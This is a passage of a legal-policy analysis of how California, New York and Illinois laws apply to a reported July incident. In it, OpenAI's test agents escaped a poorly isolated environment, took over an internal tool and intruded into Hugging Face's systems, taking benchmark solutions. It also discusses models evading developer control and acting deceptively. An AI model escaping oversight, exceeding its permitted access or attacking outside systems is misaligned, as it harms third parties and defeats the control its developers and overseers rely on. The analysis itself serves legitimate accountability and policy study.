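LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which was enacted as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." They can still raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

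The section probably cannot supply the knowledge that section 502 requires, because it only removes a defense. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and a defense matters only after that. For example, a law that stopped dog owners from arguing that the dog acted on its own would help a postal worker who sued an owner for failing to control a dangerous dog. But if the postal worker claimed that the owner had knowingly set the dog on them, they would still have to prove it. Similarly, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents did it, but it can still say that none of its staff knew, because knowledge is an element that LASST has to prove.

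LASST has a reasonable reply. In the cases legislators were worried about, staff will usually be unaware of what an agent is doing, because acting autonomously tends to involve acting without their knowledge. If a developer can always plead ignorance, it in effect regains most of the defense the section forbids. But the section would still have a substantial effect on the narrower reading. In a negligence case, for example, it would stop a developer from claiming that the AI's own choice broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Courts have had less than a year to interpret the section, and *LASST v. OpenAI* may be the first case in which they do so.

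### Unfair practices that no statute forbids

Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue. LASST is neither, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the "unlawful" branch, a violation of almost any other law also violates the Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiff must still prove the elements of that other law, so LASST's claim based on section 502 requires proof of knowledge.

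The "unfair" branch matters more for conduct that is dangerous but lawful. The leading case is *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which a phone retailer complained that one of the region's two mobile carriers was selling phones below cost to win subscribers. A separate statute banned such sales only if the seller meant to hurt competitors, and the trial court had found that the carrier didn't. The California Supreme Court agreed that the carrier had not violated that statute, but held that the sales could still be unfair. Lack of intent therefore defeated the claim under that statute but not the unfairness claim, which is the result LASST needs.

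*Cel-Tech* also limits the branch by barring courts from condemning something as unfair if the legislature has permitted it or has decided that nobody should be able to sue over it. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 was such a decision, since legislators looked closely at frontier developers and chose mainly to require disclosures from them. That argument is rather weak because the court in *Cel-Tech* distinguished between permitting an act and merely failing to prohibit it, and nothing in SB 53 permits a company to test hacking agents in a poorly isolated environment.

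A bigger difficulty is that the meaning of "unfair" is unsettled outside disputes between competitors. Some California courts weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness. Others require a link to a policy already declared in a statute or constitutional provision. OpenAI would do better under the first test than one might expect, because testing how well a model can hack is useful. LASST argues that OpenAI makes everyone else bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. It cites a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority.

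A claim under the unfair branch has already briefly outlasted other claims against OpenAI. In a group of copyright cases over training data, a federal judge dismissed the negligence claim in February 2024 but let the unfair-competition claim continue, according to Akin Gump's *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed* (2024). Later that year the judge dismissed the unfair-competition claim too, because federal copyright law displaced it.

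LASST must also show that it lost money or property. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, other organizations and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), but the doctors' group in that case had a stronger claim, having spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy.

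LASST is seeking an injunction and attorneys' fees. It is not seeking damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. One requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" computers without authorization, whether directly or through agents. If what happened in July happened again without anyone at OpenAI knowing, the company might not be violating that order. LASST has also asked for a broader ban on unfair practices, but judges are wary of injunctions that merely order a defendant to obey the law.

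OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit." Hugging Face is not a party to it (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, described Hugging Face as the obvious plaintiff and said it had not acted for "structural reasons."

On 12 November, several other nonprofits sued five developers under the same statute. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have no realistic plan for preventing the harm their technology causes. They are asking a judge to decide whether an entire industry's way of working is unfair, and courts have generally left decisions of that size to legislatures.

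### Public nuisance and California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court four days later. It appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). In the claims announced so far, the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety, not of hacking, so it can largely avoid the argument about what anyone knew of Hugging Face.

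In California, a nuisance is anything that injures health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is a public nuisance if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. A public official can ask a judge to order the defendant to remove ("abate") the nuisance. The order addresses future harm, so the state need not wait until everyone at risk has been hurt.

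The best precedent for the state is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in older California homes. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing that lead was dangerous, and the court ordered them to pay for removing it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and still tested them without their usual protections in an exploitable environment. OpenAI could have known all of this without knowing that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

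Not every court has accepted this use of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's tests are arguably a better fit than opioids or paint, because nuisance law developed to address hazards that people create on their own property and fail to keep there, such as smoke or stored explosives.

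The state may find it harder to show that a considerable number of people were affected, because Hugging Face is one company. The state therefore relies on the wider danger, arguing that any product or service that uses a computer system or the internet could be at risk next time. It also lists other intrusions, including into Australian government databases. A judge will have to decide whether a risk to almost everyone counts as an interference with a community or is too speculative.

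The claim about misleading statements is more ordinary. Under the Unfair Competition Law's "fraudulent" branch, a statement is illegal if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. A court can compare the promises with the events, and if they don't match, it matters little who or what initiated the attack.

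California is seeking an injunction, abatement, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total penalty could vary widely depending on what the judge counts as a violation. Eighty incidents at $2,500 each would come to $200,000. But in a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted 241,630 violations and imposed about $302 million in penalties, or $1,250 per violation.

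OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company told Boone that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for spotting misaligned behavior, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes the last claim, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

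The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 in the body of the case, because a violation of it could fall under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law, but public accounts of the claims mention no such violation. If the state's lawyers had thought that OpenAI clearly broke SB 53, California's frontier AI law, they would probably have emphasized it more.

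Both suits are at an early stage, and by early December 2026 there was no reported ruling on the merits of either.

### Negligence

Negligence has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. It does not require knowledge or intent. Section 1714.46 would probably be most useful in negligence cases. Californians owe a general duty to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others, and courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons.

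Hugging Face could make a good case on breach. OpenAI had already seen an agent reach the internet, it resumed the tests two days after dealing with a compromised system, and it left an available monitoring tool off. Each precaution it skipped was a small burden compared with the damage a hacking agent can do. Causation looks straightforward as well.

Damage is the harder element to prove. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak sued for income they lost when residents moved away. The California Supreme Court held that they could not recover in negligence for purely financial losses, without injury to a person or property. Hugging Face has a stronger claim because the agents interfered with its own servers. But if its main losses were staff time and the cost of replacing credentials, OpenAI would argue that those were purely financial too. Companies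 whose business suffered because they relied on Hugging Face would have a weaker claim.

The other limit is that somebody has to want to sue. Florida filed a suit over ChatGPT on 1 June that included claims of negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September it asked for an order blocking the development of models without independent oversight. The natural plaintiff for the July intrusion has not sued. A draft bill from one member of Congress, the CLAIM Act, is meant to make suits by third parties easier (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

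### Whom the company has to tell

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A safety claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. So the FTC could pursue a developer that advertised secure testing but didn't do it. A developer that makes no safety claims is much harder to accuse of deception, which gives companies a reason to say less about safety unless another law requires them to disclose it.

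Under the FTC's statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or "is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh, so the agency can act before anyone is hurt. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court confirmed that poor cybersecurity can be unfair. Three years later, another court threw out an FTC order requiring the laboratory LabMD to run a "reasonable" security program, finding it too vague to enforce. An order to contain AI agents would need to be more precise than a requirement to do so adequately, and few people know yet what precise containment rules should look like. According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

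The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies that file public reports with it to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material.

The SEC's definition of an incident fits a company that was hacked better than one whose software hacked someone else. It covers unauthorized events on or through the company's own systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. If an agent used its developer's servers to attack someone else but left those servers unharmed, the attack might not count. The July events arguably did, since the agents had also taken control of an OpenAI tool. But the rule does not apply to most privately held companies,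 and leading AI developers have been private for most of their history. Anthropic, however, was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and a listed developer would have to follow the rule.

Data-breach laws protect the people whose information a company holds. In California, a business must notify residents when an unauthorized person acquires certain unencrypted personal information about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The duty falls on the business that held the data, so in the July intrusion any duty would fall on Hugging Face, which found that the agents had taken benchmark solutions and search records. OpenAI, which caused the breach, would have no duty to notify anyone under these laws.

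Even a worse intrusion can fall outside the definition. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents reached other organizations' employee records, which contained names, birth dates and addresses. Those records would not generally trigger California's notice requirement unless they also included something like a Social Security number, bank account number or medical information.

### Before anyone is hurt

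General law offers several possible claims over the July intrusion, so talk of a legal vacuum is overstated. Hugging Face has a plausible negligence claim, and the state has a good argument about misleading statements and a respectable one about nuisance. The main gaps are criminal liability for hacking and a duty on OpenAI to tell anyone what it had found.

Existing law would cover much less if OpenAI's staff had caught the agents inside the company's own network, after they took over Artifactory but before any of them touched an outside computer. The testing would have been just as dangerous, but the hacking statutes would not apply because the agents would have attacked only OpenAI's machines. Nobody outside the company would have suffered damage, so nobody could sue for negligence, and no personal data would have been exposed, so there would be nobody to notify.

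Public nuisance, the unfair branch and the FTC's power over likely injuries might still apply. In principle, an official could use any of them to stop a dangerous test before it hurt someone. But the official would have to hear about the test first, and none of these laws requires a developer to report one. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), California served the subpoena on 29 September. OpenAI had itself announced the attack about ten weeks earlier.

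Charity law has given officials their one opportunity to impose conditions on OpenAI in advance. Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, it had to satisfy California's attorney general when it reorganised its business. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) announced concessions meant to ensure that the company would prioritise safety. The concessions did not prevent the intrusion nine months later, and the state has no such power over a developer that was never a charity.

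Otherwise, the main pressure on developers before harm occurs is the threat of a lawsuit, which depends on their being able to pay damages. In their November suit against five developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote a warning that Anthropic gave to prospective investors. Anthropic wrote that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

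## Duties to disclose how catastrophic risk is managed

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing the worst risks, to follow the plan and not to mislead anyone about it. It does not forbid building, testing or releasing a dangerous model, so a company that meets these requirements can take a very large risk and stay within the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as choosing disclosure over limits on what models can do, in the hope of building up information that later policy will need.

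Much of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a voluntary practice compulsory. In the bill's opening findings, legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Since January 2026, quietly abandoning a framework has exposed a company to a penalty, as well as the embarrassment and possible deception claim it would already have risked in 2024.

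### Who has to disclose

Operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other major modification count toward the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold applies to computation the company itself has used or intends to use, so a business that lightly adapts somebody else's frontier model seems to fall outside the law. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that had raised billions but sold almost nothing would probably not be large.

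Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from internal use.

The penalty clause also covers only large developers. A smaller developer that published nothing would violate SB 53 but face no penalty under it. The attorney general could perhaps sue it under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law.

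### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster that, in a single incident, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's work includes developing, storing and using the model as well as deploying it, so internal tests count. Property can be intangible, so it presumably includes data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count.

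The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

For murder, assault, extortion and theft, the statute's definition is close to the test Paul Ohm suggested to the Senate, which is to replace "agent" with "employee" and ask whether a crime occurred. The statute doesn't require this comparison for cyberattacks. In the July intrusion, the agents attacked another company with no human directing the individual steps, which fits the definition well except in size.

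The requirement that there be no meaningful oversight may exclude attacks that a human closely directs. If a criminal closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, the model would be under human oversight. A developer could therefore argue that this danger is not a catastrophic risk under the statute, however many people might die, unless the model also evaded someone's control. That is the plainer reading of the words, though a court might well resist it because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in favor of its purposes.

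There are also three express exclusions: lawful activity of the federal government; harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it; and information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook.

The textbook exclusion will probably cause the most argument. Many of the facts needed to make a dangerous pathogen are public, but they are scattered across papers that few people could find and combine. If a model assembles them into a working plan that was not available elsewhere, the exclusion's wording, "substantially similar form", suggests that the plan should count as new information, though no court appears to have decided the point.

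### What the developer must publish or send

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

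One of the ten subjects a developer's framework must cover under SB 53 is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. So by July, OpenAI had to have published how it managed this risk. If OpenAI promised safeguards that the July tests lacked, it violated SB 53 even though the damage was small, because the duty to comply with one's own framework has no casualty threshold. This duty looks like a more promising basis for a case against OpenAI under SB 53 than the reporting duty.

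The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It is allowed to weaken the framework. The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so it could apparently drop a test, release a model, and justify the change a few weeks later.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to fulfil its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model anyway.

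A model used only inside the company doesn't require a transparency report, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI therefore owed no such report for the research prototype that drove the July attack.

A large developer must also send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. If the developer made no assessment, it has nothing to send, although its framework must still explain how it assesses such risks. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cal OES received anything useful about OpenAI's hacking tests before July.

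Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction first. Some redaction is necessary because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But companies often have the strongest grounds for removing the results that outsiders most need to judge a risk.

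SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The bans exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly made a false announcement that every test had been completed could still put the company in violation.

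Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company that counts as large, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The total could be higher if one episode involves several violations, but the law has no rule for counting them. If a company skips a promised safety test and then uses the model for 60 days, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or 60.

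### A weak plan followed and a strong plan broken

Alder and Birch are two invented companies, both large frontier developers. Alder's framework covers all ten subjects but commits the company to very little. It requires staff to spend one afternoon testing each new model for dangerous abilities, and it lets managers release the model whatever the result if they think the benefits are greater than the risks. Alder follows the framework and accurately reports what it does.

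Birch promises to have outside experts test each model for a month and to release nothing until they are satisfied. Then a competitor announces a launch date, and Birch releases its model after two weeks of testing.

Birch has violated SB 53 and Alder has not, even though Birch's model had far more testing. If Birch also published a report saying it had completed the month of tests, that would be a further and probably more serious violation.

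Birch could have avoided the first violation by changing its framework to promise two weeks and publishing a justification. The public would at least have learned about the change, though possibly only after the release.

Alder still faces some legal risk. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." A page of vague assurances arguably contains no protocols, so the attorney general could argue that Alder had never published a compliant document. But this definition requires little of the document and hardly any actual safety. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place. If Alder's model injured someone, the plaintiff in a negligence suit could use the framework to show how little testing Alder thought necessary.

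Companies may learn to promise less. A lawyer advising Birch after this episode would probably tell it to replace "one month" with "an appropriate period", which would reduce its legal risk but make the framework much less informative.

A real dispute resembles Birch's case. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. Whether OpenAI violated the law depends on where and how it made the commitment, because SB 53 binds the company to promises in its framework, while a promise made elsewhere matters mainly if it misled people. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had put a commitment in writing that outsiders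 could compare with its conduct.

### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have treated Alder quite differently. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024, and it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage of specified kinds. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have needed yearly outside audits. Alder's afternoon of testing, followed by release regardless of the results, would be hard to defend as reasonable care.

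Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded a similar complaint that the bill's threshold could burden developers who are not at the frontier while missing small models trained more efficiently.

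SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but changed what developers above it must do. A crude threshold can do much more damage when it is used to decide who must follow strict safety rules than when it is used to decide who must publish a document. The change therefore addressed the worry about burdens, but not the worry about dangerous models below the threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may become catastrophically risky and that the state may then need another law.

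The new approach drew on the expert report Newsom had requested. Bommasani and colleagues called it "trust but verify" and described a system in which companies design their own safeguards and the state has ways to check what they say. Ziosi and colleagues note that the state still has to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be, and they think the governance of advanced AI should not stop at SB 53. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the expert report.

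SB 53 provides for trust much more fully than for verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions. Newsom, who signed the bill, said that it "does a little, not enough."

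Politics also explains some of the gap between the two bills. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 and gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, after the July incident, Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake. It is hard to know how much SB 1047 would have helped. It might have made OpenAI take more care over containment, but its duty of care also concerned very large harms, and OpenAI would have argued that such harms were unlikely.

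### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since adopted the same basic design as California's SB 53. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it then replaced almost all of the text with language taken largely from SB 53. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the Illinois law of mid-2026 as based on the California and New York laws, and suggests that the three together could become a national standard in practice.

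| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, then rewritten | Mid-2026 |
| Who must publish a framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What the framework must contain | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | A published safety framework on the model of the other two states |
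| Outside checks | Company describes how it uses outside evaluators | Same as California | Mandatory independent audits |

The words "in detail" in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* could make a practical difference. If Birch changed "one month" to "an appropriate period", California might accept the new framework while New York could object that it wasn't detailed enough. Alder's framework is terrible, but it would probably be legal in both states because it is specific.

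New York also allows larger fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement identifying its main owners and its contacts for regulators. It must also pay a share of the costs of the new state office that administers the law. It needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas California requires only written notice of a reasonable schedule.

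The rewritten law is weaker than the original in other respects. It requires no outside audits, includes no employee protections, and sets lower fines than the bill as first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that enforcement does not begin until January 2027, so the law is also largely untested.

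The spread of the design is some evidence that it is politically workable, since SB 1047 failed and California's later law, SB 53, was copied within a year. The spread isn't independent evidence that the design makes AI safer, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California before anyone had much experience of how SB 53 worked.

### Harms the definition leaves out

Critics say a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is far too high, and their best example is the July intrusion, which fell far below it.

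For the framework, though, the threshold describes the disaster a company must plan for, even if nobody has been hurt yet. A small incident can be good evidence of a catastrophic risk if it shows that agents can escape and attack well-defended systems, and a developer that ignored such evidence would have trouble claiming that a larger attack was unforeseeable. The threshold is a much bigger obstacle to incident reporting, because most categories of reportable incident require actual harm.

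SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold affects what goes into a framework. If a developer foresees that its agents might cause $300 million in damage to a hospital network without seriously injuring more than 50 people, SB 53 doesn't require it to plan for that. SB 1047's $500 million threshold wouldn't have covered it either. With a threshold as low as $10 million, frameworks would have to discuss a great many ordinary software failures, and the serious risks might get less attention. No number is obviously right, but one between $10 million and $1 billion seems easier to defend than the current figure, given how much damage conventional cyberattacks already cause.

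The words "single incident" exclude other harms. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides over two years, the deaths would probably count as 200 separate incidents, which none of the three routes clearly covers. Discrimination, loss of privacy and large-scale deception of voters are also mostly outside the definition, because they don't usually kill people or destroy property all at once.

Disclosure duties limited to catastrophic risk leave out other harms, and the usual reply is that other laws can deal with those. Discrimination law already applies to an employer that uses AI to choose whom to hire, and families can sue over a chatbot's part in a death. The main argument for leaving slower harms to general law is that courts and legislatures have more time to react to them. This division is reasonable as long as nobody treats compliance with SB 53 as proof that a model is safe in general,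 because a company could publish an excellent plan for preventing bioweapons attacks and also sell a product that harms children.

The reply is weaker for human-directed cyberattacks, which can be as sudden and destructive as attacks by an unsupervised agent. It is difficult to see why a developer's catastrophe plan should cover one and not the other. Developers may cover both voluntarily, since testing a model's hacking ability doesn't require knowing who will misuse it. If so, extending the definition would add little to their work.

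### No minimum standard of safety

The more basic problem in the Alder example is that SB 53 doesn't require any particular test or safeguard, or forbid developers from releasing a model that fails its tests. In the bill's findings, the legislature says that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the operative text doesn't require that care.

John Bailey defends this design in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors limited regulation. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer can change its own framework in a week. If legislators had instead written a test for dangerous hacking ability into law in early 2025, it would probably have suited models that could work for about an hour,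 and developers might have kept running it because they had to, long after it stopped being informative.

Publication may also put some pressure on companies to improve their standards. Customers, insurers, investors and journalists can compare Alder's framework with Birch's and ask why Alder tests for only an afternoon. If most companies adopt a precaution, a plaintiff can argue that a company without it was negligent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, which could make such comparisons easier.

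This pressure probably won't be enough. Most people who might die in a catastrophe are not the developer's customers, so they can't punish it by buying something else. A company in a close race may gain far more from an early release than it would lose from bad publicity or a $1 million fine. Frameworks are also hard to compare if they all use vague language, and SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague.

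Legislators could add a minimum standard without writing technical details into the statute. They could bring back a duty of reasonable care and let courts work out what it requires, as they do for other dangerous activities. Or they could keep the present design but forbid a company to release a model that fails the company's own tests. The second rule would be easy to understand, but it would encourage companies to set easy tests, so the tests would need some outside review. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request after the July incident.

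### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to silence people and to force them to speak, and it protects companies too. Whether a disclosure law survives depends largely on how strictly a court reviews it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts commonly apply to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

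Courts review some commercial disclosure requirements even more leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the lawyer to disclose those potential costs. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as health and safety.

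The Supreme Court limited this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, even those that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. It reasoned that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

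SB 53 looks better than the law in *NIFLA* in one important way. A developer describes its own product and practices in its own words. A developer that honestly and reasonably believes its model poses no catastrophic risk can say so.

But two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, could make SB 53 harder for the state to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the requirement forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject. A developer could make the same argument against SB 53, because its framework has to explain how it assesses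 the risk of AI catastrophes, and experts disagree sharply over how likely these are.

California would answer that those laws were about which lawful speech companies should allow or discourage, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That difference seems real. Requiring a chemical plant to explain how it prevents explosions doesn't usually look like an attack on free speech, even if engineers disagree about how likely an explosion is.

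A pending case may show how broadly the Ninth Circuit will apply its 2024 reasoning. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague (procedural history in AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*). On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

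The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between companies' models, according to an extract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). On this view, a disclosure can count as commercial even if it isn't an advertisement or an offer. xAI had asked for strict scrutiny, but the court applied intermediate scrutiny, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough.

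xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Legal experts told Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine transparency laws far beyond training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief by a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports disclosure, arguing that the public needs more information about systems that a few large companies control.

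The district court's reasoning would protect some parts of SB 53 better than others. A transparency report accompanies a product and can help customers choose, much as a summary of training data can. Customers don't see the confidential summaries of internal risk, so California would have to defend those on other grounds, perhaps by pointing out that governments require confidential reports from businesses on many subjects, usually without constitutional trouble. The ban on misleading statements is probably the safest part, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial speech.

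The effect of a ruling for xAI would depend on its grounds. A narrow ruling about trade secrets would do limited damage to SB 53, which already lets developers redact them. If the court instead applied strict scrutiny to compelled disclosures about AI generally, SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks would be at serious risk of being struck down. The law has a severability clause, so its employee protections could survive without that requirement. But the duty to comply with a framework would have little effect if the state could no longer require a company to publish one.

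## Duties to report dangerous incidents

Under SB 53's other main duty, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. California's reporting form must cover four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The reporting section doesn't let Cal OES demand further details, so the state would have to rely on other powers, such as the attorney general's subpoenas.

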